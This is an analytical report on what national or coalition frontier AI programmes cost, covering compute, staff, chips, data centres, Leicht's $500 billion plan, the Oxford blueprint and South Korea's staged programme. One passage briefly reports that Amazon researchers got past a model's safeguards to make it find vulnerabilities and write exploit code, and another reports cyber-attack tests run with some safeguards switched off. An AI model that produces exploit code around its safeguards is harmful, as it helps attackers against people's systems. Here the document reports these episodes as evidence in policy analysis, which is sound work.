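In 2024, the standard estimate was that the cost of training frontier AI models was growing by a factor of 2.4 a year. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) calculated this rate in *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* from the hardware and energy costs of final training runs since 2016, and expected the largest runs to cost more than $1 billion by 2027. When they priced the same runs at cloud rental rates, the growth rate was similar but the costs were about twice as high on average. Estimates based on rental prices may therefore overstate what a developer that owns its hardware pays.

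The latest estimates cover all of a company's computing. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimated that compute spending was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Epoch AI expects OpenAI to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 figure. These totals include computing for customers, so they don't show whether the cost of the final training run is also growing faster than before.

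According to leaked accounts reported by TechSpot, OpenAI spent $7.81 billion on research and development in 2024 and $19.18 billion in 2025, of which $10.59 billion went to Microsoft. The 2024 total is consistent with Epoch AI's estimate of $5 billion for research compute, which would leave $2.8 billion for staff and everything else. OpenAI declined to comment on the accounts, according to Quartz (2026). If the accounts are right, a state that based its 2025 budget on OpenAI's 2024 research and development spending would have had about 40 per cent of what OpenAI spent that year.

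The best evidence for 2026 comes from Anthropic, which disclosed its finances before listing its shares in November. According to Sacra, its compute and infrastructure expense was $9.863 billion in the third quarter. Press reports collected by Epoch AI indicate that about 60 per cent of its compute spending went on research in 2025. If that share were unchanged, research compute would now cost about $24 billion a year. This estimate is probably too high, because Anthropic's revenue has grown much faster than its compute spending, so customers presumably use a larger share of the machines.

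The same disclosure, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), shows how far ahead a frontier developer now has to commit its spending. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports purchase commitments and leases of about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing. Some of the payments run to 2045, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026), and $213.8 billion of the total is conditional or can be terminated. The total excludes a further $150 billion to $175 billion of expected compute payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

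The promised $895 billion covers many years and many models, and much of the computing will serve customers, so it is not a suitable price for one frontier attempt in a decision tree. But about three-quarters of it carries no disclosed condition or right to terminate. A state that made similar promises would have given up most of its later chances to stop.

Anthropic can make such commitments because customers cover most of its costs. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. On that measure, reaching the frontier had used only about $10 billion of investors' money. A state with a frontier model but few paying users would have to pay nearly all of the cost itself.

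### Researchers and AI agents

Staff are a large part of a developer's costs, though their share depends on what the total includes. Cottier and colleagues examined GPT-3, OPT-175B (Meta's attempt to replicate GPT-3), GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. Research staff, including their equity in the company, accounted for 29 to 49 per cent of development cost, while hardware accounted for 47 to 67 per cent and energy for only 2 to 6 per cent.

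Staff costs were a lower share of spending at the two Chinese companies. In Epoch AI's breakdown, MiniMax spent $48 million of its $314 million on staff over nine months, or 15 per cent, and Z.ai spent $72 million of its $312 million over six months, or 23 per cent. Those totals include the cost of serving customers and other business expenses. If only staff and research compute are counted, the staff share rises to 25 per cent for MiniMax and 28 per cent for Z.ai, just below Cottier and colleagues' range.

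MiniMax spent about $64 million a year on staff and Z.ai about $144 million. These figures are a useful guide to what a full team of this kind would cost a state, though a programme in a richer country may have to pay more per person, and a first team could be much smaller.

Pay is far higher at the frontier. OpenAI's stock awards to staff reached $2.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese news report that cites the Wall Street Journal. At that rate, OpenAI gives its staff more than $10 billion in stock a year, about 70 times Z.ai's total staff bill. The figure covers the whole company, so it doesn't show what a senior researcher earns. Lu and colleagues write that the best engineers get pay packages comparable to those of professional athletes. An analyst should therefore try a wide range of salaries, especially for the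 few people who have led a large training run before.

Training exercises are cheap by comparison. *Puro-2B* (2026) gives in its title a cost of under $5,090 for training a small model on consumer graphics cards. The run took about 22,500 GPU-hours, or less than 23 cents per GPU-hour. Singapore's adaptation of a model with 9 billion parameters took 1,350 hours on more powerful chips, which would cost $2,700 at $2 an hour. Nearly all the cost of the talent stage therefore goes to paying people, at least until they start using AI agents heavily.

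AI agents now do part of the research, and they are expensive. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. At that rate, one researcher would use $600,000 of AI over a year of 250 working days, and a team of 50 would use $30 million. The average could be higher than the median if a few researchers use far more than the rest.

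A state buying the same service would pay close to OpenAI's list prices, which are presumably higher than OpenAI's own cost. It would also depend on a foreign supplier for its research and could be cut off suddenly again, as in June 2026. The state could instead run open-weight models on its own machine, but its researchers would then have somewhat weaker agents and less computing left for experiments. Cottier and colleagues' staff shares come from models developed before such agents existed, so they are a poor guide to this expense.

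### Chips, power and rent

The price of a leading Nvidia chip rose from $5,700 in 2016 to $34,000 for the H100 in 2022, according to Epoch AI's overview of chips. Epoch AI reports elsewhere that the newer GB300 costs about 5.5 times the 2016 price after adjusting for inflation, which implies a little over $40,000. The GB300 is also about 37 times as cost-effective as the 2016 chip.

Apertus was trained on 4,096 chips. Buying that many H100s at their launch price would cost about $139 million. Epoch AI notes that chip prices exclude the substantial cost of servers, clusters and buildings.

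The cost of a very large site is easier to estimate from the price of a whole gigawatt. Epoch AI's finance page puts a typical American data centre of that size at $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run. Epoch AI's database of large sites gives $44 billion, with $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for the rest. The database also gives a lower figure, closer to $30 billion, per gigawatt of total site power, which includes cooling and other overheads as well as servers. Mixing the two definitions produces an error of almost half.

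How long the equipment lasts affects the annual cost more than the price of electricity does. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt site costs about $8.5 billion a year when the expense is spread over the site's life. The figure is $7 billion if the servers last seven years and $13 billion if they last three. Electricity costs only about $0.6 billion a year under the same model's assumptions. Leading chips have typically stayed in use for frontier training until about four years after their release. A state content with a base model can keep its chips longer, so it spends less per year on the same machine than a state trying to stay at the frontier.

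Costs also depend on location. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* estimates that building a 400-megawatt data centre, excluding computing hardware, costs about $2.4 billion in China and $4 billion in the United States.

Renting chips is much cheaper than buying them for a single model. At $2 an hour per chip, the 90 days that the Apertus team considers realistic would cost $17.7 million, about an eighth of the price of the chips alone. A buyer would have to keep an H100 busy for nearly two years before the saved rent covered its price, and longer to cover the server, building and power.

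But $2 per GPU-hour may be far too low for computing rented at short notice in 2026. Rolfes (2026), in *Anthropic*, describes a contract under which Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for more than 220,000 GPUs and can leave at 90 days' notice. That is up to $7.80 per GPU-hour, or less if the true capacity is well above the stated minimum. The chips are probably newer than those DeepSeek used. The rent comes to $15 billion a year. By comparison, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that the hardware in xAI's Colossus, which needed a similar amount of power, cost $7 billion in March 2025.

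Buyers of short-term computing pay a premium partly to avoid a long commitment. Rijo reports that Anthropic used $5.0 billion of short-term computing in the third quarter, and that it cost significantly more than comparable capacity under multi-year contracts. A state faces the same trade-off between a low hourly price and the freedom to stop. At $7.80 an hour, the realistic version of the Apertus run would cost about $69 million.

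Money doesn't guarantee prompt delivery. Epoch AI's overview of chips describes a shortage of the fast memory that chips need, which only three companies make in quantity. In its timelines of large American data centres, Epoch AI assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished, or later if power or cooling is delayed. That time comes on top of planning, construction and the wait for a grid connection.

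Power is a serious national limit only at the largest scale. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* calculates that 30 gigawatts would be about 25 per cent of Japan's generating capacity, 50 per cent of France's and 90 per cent of the United Kingdom's. One gigawatt would be about 3 per cent of British capacity, which is a lot for one site but not impossible. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 and has expanded since. Matching the 2025 figure would cost about $57 billion at $30 billion per gigawatt of site power.

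### Costs by stage

The ranges below combine published figures with the calculations above. The compute row gives the cost of buying a machine, while the base model and frontier rows count its use at rental prices or as a yearly expense. Adding the rows together without adjusting for this would count the same chips twice.

| Stage | Range of cost | Source | How far apart the sources lie |
|---|---|---|---|
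| Talent | $64 million to $144 million a year for the staff of a Chinese developer; about $600,000 a year per researcher for AI agents | Epoch AI, from listing documents; OpenAI | Z.ai's staff bill is about twice MiniMax's; OpenAI's stock awards alone are about 70 times Z.ai's |
| Compute | About $139 million for 4,096 chips without servers or buildings; $30 billion to $44 billion per gigawatt | Epoch AI; Epoch AI | A factor of 1.5 per gigawatt, mostly from the definition of power; a factor of 5 in rental prices |
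| Base model | $3 million to $18 million for the final run at $2 an hour; roughly $50 million to $125 million for all research compute behind a $12 million run | Lu and colleagues; *Apertus*; Denain and Wu | A factor of 6 between final runs; a factor of 2.4 in the allowance for experiments |
| Frontier attempt | $7.8 billion for a year's research and development in 2024; $19.2 billion in 2025; perhaps $24 billion for research compute alone in 2026 | TechSpot; Sacra, with the 2025 research share from Epoch AI | A factor of 3, mostly because of growth between years |

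## Expert cost plans, and the dispute over stopping short of the frontier

Company accounts show what frontier work costs a developer that already has a team, machines and customers. A government with few of these needs a plan, which can only be a guess about an attempt nobody has made. The most detailed guess so far is *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026). Anton Leicht, an analyst at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, wrote it just after the United States cut off access to the leading AI model, and his argument starts from that event.

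### The cut-off of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of cybersecurity partners. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Fable 5 led on nearly every benchmark the company tested.

Three days later the government ordered the company to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and its own employees. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the Commerce Department had used national security export controls. The order arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and contained no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*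 (2026). Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone but left its other models running.

The cause was a report from Amazon, whose researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in the finding, states in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models, including a Chinese one, could do the same.

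On 26 June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after the order. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

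*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists the terms on which the controls ended, taken from a letter by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. The Commerce Department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed. OpenAI had meanwhile limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request.

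An analyst who adds "the supplier cuts access" to a tree therefore has to specify its length and breadth as well as its probability. This cut-off lasted less than three weeks and removed the best model but not the second best, so a foreign ministry could have switched to Anthropic's Opus 4.8 the same evening. The episode is good evidence that Washington can act overnight and will let Americans back in first, but much weaker evidence that it would shut its allies out for years. Leicht's argument depends on a longer and broader cut-off, and he wrote before he could know how this one would end.

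### Leicht's $500 billion

The argument is that a state needs its own frontier model, whatever the cost, if frontier AI gives its owners a decisive economic and military advantage and the United States is an unreliable supplier. Leicht doubts these premises. He offers the plan both to readers who want to carry it out and to readers who will take its cost as proof that nobody should.

He estimates the cost at about $500 billion over four years. He thinks no middle power could pay that alone, so he proposes a coalition of the European Union, Canada and Australia, with an open invitation to Britain, Japan and South Korea.

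| Item | Leicht's figure | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| About 3 million chips, in data centres | $275–300 billion | 57–59% |
| Political support | $80 billion | 16% |
| Staff | $65 billion | 13% |
| Rented computing and existing supercomputers | $25 billion | 5% |
| Existing AI firms | $25 billion | 5% |
| Electricity, power plants and grid | $13 billion | 3% |
| Foreign AI agents | $3 billion | under 1% |
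| **Sum** | **$486–511 billion** | |

The budget lines add up to roughly the stated total, but the staff line is less consistent. Leicht allows $2.5 billion for about seven founders, $10 billion for about 150 senior researchers, $40 billion for about 3,000 technical staff, and at least $10 billion to replace the shares that recruits forfeit when they leave American companies, which adds up to at least $62.5 billion. His $10 billion for senior researchers also looks too high by his own figures, because 150 people at $5–8 million a year would cost $3–4.8 billion over four years.

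Other budget lines can be checked against market figures, with mixed results. Leicht expects the chips to need 5 to 6 gigawatts, which works out at $46–60 billion per gigawatt. Epoch AI's estimate is close to $30 billion per gigawatt of total site power. Leicht justifies the higher figure by arguing that the coalition would have little experience of building such sites and would be entering a crowded market. His $3 billion for foreign AI agents over 18 months is closer to market rates. If each of his roughly 3,150 staff used $600,000 of AI a year, the rate implied by OpenAI's median researcher, the bill for that period would be $2.8 billion.

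The $3 billion he sets aside for electricity is probably too low. At Epoch AI's American rates it would power the finished sites for about a year, and Woodward and Rogoyski put European industrial prices at roughly double the American ones. But tripling the allowance would add little more than 1 per cent to the plan's total cost.

Leicht says he is no expert on chips and data centres and that his numbers "might be off by a lot". He claims only that they are the right order of magnitude. He sized the computing to match what one large American developer had scheduled by June 2026, and the commitments Anthropic disclosed in November suggest this benchmark has since changed.

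The $80 billion for political support has no counterpart in the companies' accounts. It would fund cheaper industrial electricity and payments to regions that host data centres and to people the project harms. Leicht calls it "effectively a package of bribes", but he thinks the coalition needs it to survive the years before it has a frontier model to show. The payments would also give some groups a reason to keep the project going whether or not it worked. An analyst who includes this cost should therefore raise the probability that governments continue after a failure.

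The plan restricts stopping in a second way. Leicht wants members to commit most of their money, talent and infrastructure at the outset, on terms that prevent a defector from withdrawing its contribution, because Washington would have every incentive to lure members away one at a time. This is sensible for a coalition, since each member's freedom to leave is a risk to the others, but it also removes most of the coalition's freedom to stop.

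The members could keep some of that freedom by barring individual exits and setting dates on which they decide together whether to continue. Leicht would begin by approaching the founders, so the first decision could come after that step, when little money has been spent. The founders' pay is about 0.5 per cent of the budget, and if nobody suitable accepts, the members could stop before ordering 3 million chips.

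### The Oxford blueprint and a cheaper British plan

Seven months before Leicht, a group that included the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio had made the case for a similar coalition. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, published through Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, give no total budget. They project the cost of the leading training run and the leading computing cluster in each year:

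| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading training run | $0.5 billion | $1.1 billion | $2.8 billion | $6.6 billion |
| Leading cluster | $3 billion | $5.7 billion | $10.8 billion | $20.6 billion |

The first row starts from the $480 million cost of hardware and electricity for xAI's Grok-4 and multiplies it by 2.4 each year. The second starts from the cost of the hardware behind Grok-3 and multiplies it by 1.9 each year. Neither row includes staff costs. Abecassis and colleagues warn that the method has significant limitations and that a leading company may undertake several such projects in one year. They also list forecasts far above their own. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected training runs costing $5–10 billion by 2026, and the investor Leopold Aschenbrenner expected clusters costing hundreds of billions by 2028.

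The $20.6 billion estimate is for a single cluster, so it isn't directly comparable with Leicht's $275–300 billion. A coalition that bought one leading cluster a year from 2027 to 2030 would spend about $145 billion if costs kept growing by a factor of 1.9 a year. The $3 billion starting point may be too low, since the study that supplied the growth rate put the hardware in xAI's Colossus at $7 billion in March 2025. Starting from $7 billion raises the total to about $338 billion. Leicht's figure falls between these two totals, which is some reassurance about its size, but all three assume that the frontier will keep getting more expensive at roughly its recent pace.

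The two plans disagree mainly on whether a coalition has to pay for that pace. Abecassis and colleagues think it need not match American spending in the short term. They point to DeepSeek and the French company Mistral, which came fairly close to the frontier for less, and they count on Europe's public supercomputers and five planned "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 chips each. Leicht answers that the well-known low cost figures for Chinese models leave out experiments, later training, and the computing used by a developer's own coding agents. The spending records support his point about experiments.

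His plan needs about six times as many chips as the five gigafactories would hold at their stated minimum. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, a single American machine, Colossus 2, already has about 550,000 chips. Europe's planned sites would be useful for a base model but look small for a frontier attempt in 2028.

Woodward and Rogoyski, of the University of Surrey, offer a British alternative for states that start with little or nothing. They would spend tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars on domestic machines to run open-weight or licensed models, single-digit millions on each model adapted to national needs, and tens of millions a year on testing and skills. Over four years that might come to a thousandth of Leicht's budget. In the tree, the money pays for talent, some compute and the adaptation branch. The programme then stops, leaving the state with a capability they describe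 as "a floor, not parity".

### Costs without odds

A plan like Leicht's is most useful for showing which estimates matter. Chips, data centres, rented machines and energy make up about 65 per cent of his total. If the main data centres cost 10 per cent more than he expects, the overrun would exceed his whole budget for buying existing firms. An analyst with limited time should therefore focus on estimating the price of computing and accept rough figures for most of the rest.

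Listing the purchases also shows that two chance points a simple tree would treat as separate are connected. The coalition would buy its chips from Nvidia, and Washington could block the sale. Leicht's remedy is to threaten to withhold the chipmaking machines and materials that American companies need, which he admits is "a highly risky bet". Washington is most likely to block chips when it also blocks models. The project would then also lose its foreign coding agents, and its researchers could no longer study the leading models by using them. A tree that gives "access is cut" and "the attempt succeeds" independent odds will overstate the programme's value, because a sovereign frontier model would be hardest to build when it was most valuable.

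Neither plan includes a probability of success. Leicht expects a rudimentary model, a few months behind the frontier, within months of the first clusters starting up. He suspects the project might deploy a frontier model about two years after launch if things go well, but he doesn't say how likely they are to go well. Abecassis and colleagues call the goal feasible, which doesn't rule out a low probability of success.

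An analyst can use a cost plan to calculate what probability of success the project would need to break even. Leicht wants the treasuries to own the resulting company, as European governments once owned much of Airbus. Bove reports that investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026. If success produced a company worth that much and failure left nothing, a $500 billion project would need a 52 per cent chance of success to break even, before any discounting. That is a lot to expect of a team that does not yet exist. The members might accept worse odds for the sake of security. But Leicht estimates that a new frontier system helps for only about three months before the next one is due, so the spending would have to continue.

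The required odds would also fall if something valuable survived a failure. Leicht thinks that, for his purpose, nothing would.

### Is a model behind the frontier worth having?

Leicht considers a "fast-follower", a developer that stays a steady few months behind the leaders, and finds it pointless in both of the futures he can imagine. If Washington locks up the best models, second-best ones will not protect a state from those who own the best. If Washington keeps selling, the state can import something better for less. The stopping value of a base model can be written to fit this argument:

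S = qL + (1 − q)H

Here q is the probability that foreign suppliers cut access while the model is still useful. L is the model's value after running costs if they cut access, and H is its value after running costs if they don't. Leicht in effect sets L at zero and H at zero or less. If he is right, S can't be positive at any value of q, so his critics can't answer him by arguing that the future is uncertain and a state needs insurance. They have to show that L or H is above zero.

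Lu and colleagues do this mainly for H. A government with its own model can decide how the model handles national history or political questions, fit it to national law, and cover languages that foreign companies neglect. The team's skills remain useful to universities and local firms. Jurisdiction also matters, even if no supplier ever cuts off access. Chatham House, the London policy institute, describes growing concern over the CLOUD Act of 2018, which lets American authorities compel companies based in the United States to hand over data stored abroad.

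A state could get many of these benefits more cheaply by adapting an open-weight model. The stopping value of a model trained from scratch should therefore include only the benefits that adaptation would not provide, mainly knowledge of the training data and the ability to make another model if foreign developers stop releasing theirs.

Any such value also depends on people using the model. Lu and colleagues cite a market survey in which three American companies received 88 per cent of business spending on access to language models. They also note that New York City spent over $600,000 on a legal chatbot, then shut it down because its advice was unreliable. H can be negative, because a government might push domestic firms towards the national model to justify its cost. Leicht warns that forcing a weaker product on them would likely be disastrous.

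The effects of a cut-off are harder to judge. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that much defensive cybersecurity work, such as sorting alerts, reviewing code and deciding which flaws to fix first, does not need a frontier model. They also report the best available measurement of the gap between open-weight and closed models. In July 2026, British and American government testers ran the open-weight Kimi K3 against a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break through. It reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. It finished the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models finished six or seven times. On a separate test of 41 software flaws, it never ran code of its choosing, the most serious outcome, while the best closed models did so on about 20. The testers had switched off some of the closed models' safeguards, so the results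 compare maximum abilities.

On the network test, the trailing model got more than half as far as the leaders but succeeded about a sixth as often. Setting L at zero is too pessimistic for work where partial ability still has some value, such as sorting alerts. Leicht is much closer to the truth when the work is a contest with an opponent who has the best model.

A state can have a model like Kimi K3 without training one itself. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to keep lawful copies of such models and the machines to run them, partly because of reports in July 2026 that Washington was considering restrictions on Chinese models. Song, Tsukioka and colleagues (2026) take a similar position in *Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, a Tony Blair Institute paper. They would have states secure access to foreign frontier models, keep enough domestic computing for health care and national security,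 and leave frontier training to others. On either view, a state has most of its protection by the end of the compute stage, and training a base model adds to it only as the stored copies become outdated.

Skills and bargaining power are the least settled part of the dispute. Lu and colleagues think that even a country with no hope of joining the leaders can gain bargaining power with suppliers and neighbours. Christoph (2026) is sceptical, arguing in *What Sovereign AI Budgets Actually Buy* that bargaining power comes from holding a position that others cannot abandon without unacceptable losses, so a capability that many countries share adds none. Switzerland gives its Apertus model away, so it has nothing to withhold. Christoph doesn't call the model a waste, but he would charge it to research or standard-setting rather than to the sovereignty budget.

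Christoph would have a finance ministry ask which national objective a purchase serves, how much leverage it creates, whether the country can use that leverage, and what the same money would achieve elsewhere. For instance, contracts with several suppliers can preserve the option to leave one for far less than building would cost, provided someone has tested the switch. In the decision tree, this means splitting each stopping value by purpose and comparing it with the next-best use of the money. He accepts small early investments as options if each has a limited loss and a date by which the ministry must renew or close it.

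Leicht grants that fast-followers slightly weaken American leverage, give secure access where the frontier doesn't matter, and let their owners train on private data. He would encourage them through ordinary economic policy. Abecassis and colleagues similarly say that a failed coalition would still have attracted researchers, built infrastructure and collected data, but would not have ended its members' dependence. Much of the disagreement is therefore about which benefits to count. A state should use a stopping value near Leicht's if it wants only protection from a long cut-off, but can use a higher one if it also wants language coverage and skilled people.

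The value assigned to a base model on its own changes what the tree recommends. Suppose a base model costs 30 and has an 80 per cent chance of turning out well, and a bad one is worth nothing. The frontier attempt then costs 100 and pays 250 if it succeeds. If it fails, the state is left with the base model, which is worth 0 on Leicht's view and, say, 50 on that of Lu and colleagues.

| Odds of reaching the frontier | Base model worth | Best course | Value of programme | Lost by renouncing the attempt |
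|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 | Do not start | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 50 | Build the base model, then stop | 10 | 0 |
| 60% | 0 | Go for the frontier | 10 | 10 |
| 60% | 50 | Go for the frontier | 26 | 16 |

Attempting the frontier is worthwhile at odds above 40 per cent if the base model is worth nothing, as on Leicht's view, and above 50 per cent if it is worth 50. At poor odds, the attempt is not worthwhile on either view, but the two views differ on whether to start the programme at all. At good odds, a promise never to attempt the frontier would make the programme not worth starting on Leicht's view, but the base model would still be worth building on the other.

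## A programme under way: South Korea's staged competition and frontier project

South Korea has been running a staged national programme since June 2025, whereas Leicht's coalition is still only a proposal. The science ministry chose five teams to build foundation models (also called base models). It supplies chips and data, evaluates the models every few months, drops some teams and gives the rest more chips. After three evaluations two teams should remain, and the ministry will support them until the end of 2027, according to the Korean news report *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다* (이, 2026).

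The target is at least 95 per cent of the performance of the world's leading models, according to *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026). The ministry compares the teams' models with those released in the previous six months, so the standard rises as the leading models improve.

South Korea started partway through the decision tree. Some contestants already had engineers and models (LG presented its EXAONE 4.0 in July 2025), so the state could skip most of the talent stage and pay mainly for compute. The firms put in money too. An industry official told Nam that they had committed significant resources, so the competition has cost more than the government has spent on it.

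At each evaluation the ministry decides which teams to keep, but the rules set no conditions for ending the whole competition. *Korea bets W4.7tr on frontier AI* (Jie, 2026) quotes Ryu Je-myung, the vice minister who speaks for the project, on the last cut: "We will select two. That is certain." Dropping teams lets the state move chips to whichever has done best, but two teams still go through even if all the models are poor. An analyst should therefore draw these evaluations as choices between teams and add a "stop" branch only where the government could plausibly take it.

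### The cuts of January and August 2026

In the first evaluation, in January 2026, the ministry eliminated the teams led by NC AI and by Naver Cloud, part of the internet company Naver. Nam reports that the eliminated firms had failed to meet the ministry's criteria and that the decision caused controversy. The ministry then held an additional selection to fill a vacant place, which went to the startup Motif Technologies. Motif therefore joined after the other teams had been through a full stage.

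The second evaluation ended on 18 August. Lee (2026), in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*, gives the scoring for the four teams:

| Part of the evaluation | Maximum points | Average score | Gap between best and worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 40 | 22.5 | 4.0 |
| Expert reviews | 35 | 28.8 | 2.4 |
| User reviews | 25 | 17.6 | 5.0 |

Motif lost, although its model scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used composite of tests. The ministry said this score ranked the model tenth in the world and first among those from outside the United States and China. Ryu explained that Motif had outstanding technology but did somewhat worse on usability and applicability.

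In the published figures, benchmarks carried the most points, but user reviews separated the teams more, which helps explain this result. A team that led on benchmarks by the full 4 points could lose more than that by coming last in user reviews. The ministry did not publish individual scores, so outsiders can't tell how close Motif came.

The ministry's criteria were reasonable for a programme meant to produce useful models. It praised LG's model for reliability, SK Telecom's for its performance in mathematics and Korean and its large commercial deployments, and Upstage's for its use in the web portal Daum and its work with a Korean chipmaker. These qualities raise a base model's stopping value. But two weeks after removing Motif, the government proposed a budget for getting closer to the frontier, and the same qualities are a weaker guide to which team could get closest.

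In a decision tree, success at one stage improves the odds at the next only if the test measures what the next stage needs. Korea's August evaluation partly measured something else, so passing it does not justify giving the surviving teams much better odds at the frontier.

### The turn towards the frontier

Ryu traces the change of plan to April 2026, when Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos. He says the government and Korean companies agreed that competition had entered a different phase. In August the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, said the project's evaluation system lagged behind global standards. By late September the Korean press was reporting that the ministry might cancel the final evaluation. Bae replied on Facebook that the evaluation would go ahead and that Korea had to pursue frontier AI at the same time.

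On 2 October Ryu set out a plan with two tracks. The competition will continue, with more emphasis on industry-specific models, and a separate frontier project will start in 2027. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) reports that the ministry had considered whether to keep giving chips to competing firms or to pool everything. The firms in the competition told it that reaching the frontier would require pooling. They stood to gain from a larger budget, but critics had already complained that the competition took too long and at first spread the chips over too many teams.

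The government will put about 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) into the frontier project as equity, and private investors must match that amount. The state would own a stake in whatever the project produces, possibly through a company created for the purpose, so that the public can share in the returns. The state could also sell its stake if it wanted to leave the project, though the stake may be worth little by then.

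서 (2026), in *[2027 예산안] 과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*, lists the main budget lines:

- 3.85 trillion won, which most reports round to 3.9 trillion, for 10,000 processors of the class of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin
- 800 billion won for about a trillion tokens of high-quality training data
- 25 billion won for a programme to train frontier AI specialists

These lines add up to 4.675 trillion won, which probably explains why some reports give the total as 4.6 trillion and others as 4.7 trillion.

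### What the money buys

The chip budget is 385 million won per processor, or about $285,000 at the exchange rate of early October. Leicht's coalition would pay $92,000 to $100,000 per chip, including data centres, so Korea has budgeted about three times as much. The price of the chip alone can't explain the difference, since Nvidia's previous generation costs a little over $40,000.

Part of the gap may come from how the ministry counts. Nvidia sells Vera Rubin as a module with two graphics processors and one central processor. If the ministry means 10,000 modules, Korea would get 20,000 graphics processors at about $143,000 each. The budget may also cover networking, buildings and several years of running costs. Korea is buying a small quantity of a new product during a shortage of the memory that product needs, which probably raises the price. The final contract could be cheaper, since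 the figure is a budget for a class of chip.

These explanations affect a tree differently. If the budget includes years of running costs, the analyst must not count them again in later stages. If Korea is paying more because it is a small buyer, other small states should expect to pay more too. At Leicht's price the same money would buy about 30,000 chips, so it is worth running the tree with both figures.

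The data budget comes to about $590 per million tokens, an expense that published costs of training runs usually leave out. At that rate, the 15 trillion tokens used to train Apertus would have cost nearly $9 billion, so the ministry presumably intends to buy scarce or specially made data and get ordinary text elsewhere.

With matching private money, the project would have about $7 billion. That is slightly less than OpenAI spent on research and development in 2024, and little more than a third of what it spent in 2025. According to 이, Ryu told reporters that catching up with the richest American companies was not a realistic aim, but that Korea might come close to the best Chinese open models.

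That lower aim looks affordable compared with the research compute budgets of MiniMax and Z.ai, which are each under $250 million. Neither budget covers a 2027 model, and Korea will pay more for its chips, but $7 billion leaves a large margin for those higher costs.

A model that matches the best open-weight ones would still trail the frontier by a few months, so Korea's project falls just short of a true frontier attempt and resembles the fast-follower approach that Leicht considers pointless. President Lee Jae Myung was more ambitious in a budget speech, where he called for world-leading performance and described the model as a national strategic asset (Stan, 2026, *'We will invest 21.3 trillion won'*). The odds of success depend heavily on which goal the analyst uses.

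### The decisions of this winter

Parliament approved the budget on 2 December by 181 votes to 34, with 36 abstentions (박, 2026, *'사상 최대' 825조원 내년 예산안 국회 통과…정부안보다 4.1조 순증*). It approved the science ministry's AI budget at the proposed 9.4 trillion won. Of this, 4.6 trillion won is for the chips, data and people needed to start work on a top-tier model (박, 2026, *과기정통부 내년 예산 29.7조 확정...AI에 9.4조 투입*).

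The main dispute was over the source of the money, a new Future Response Fund that collects extra tax revenue from the semiconductor boom. The opposition wanted to use that revenue to repay government debt. The compromise cut the fund's 2027 spending from 45.4 trillion to 39 trillion won, largely by moving 11 projects, such as child and marriage benefits, to other accounts, according to 이데일리's *미래대응기금 사업비 6.4조원 줄어…혼인·출산지원금 등 11개 이관* (2026). The government may change 20 per cent of the fund's spending without asking parliament, rather than the 30 per cent it had proposed, according to The Korea Times' *National Assembly passes record 825 trillion won budget for 2027* (2026).

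The remaining steps follow quickly:

| Date | Step | Role in the tree |
|---|---|---|
| 2 December 2026 | Parliament approves the money | Decision point |
| Soon after the vote | Ministry invites bids for the frontier project | Shows who is willing to take part |
| End of January 2027 | Third stage of the competition ends | Chance point |
| Mid-February 2027 | Ministry picks two finalists | Choice between teams |
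| February 2027 at the earliest | Ministry chooses where to invest | Decision point |
| March 2027 | Frontier project starts | Large payments can begin |
| End of 2027 | Support for the finalists ends | Decision point |

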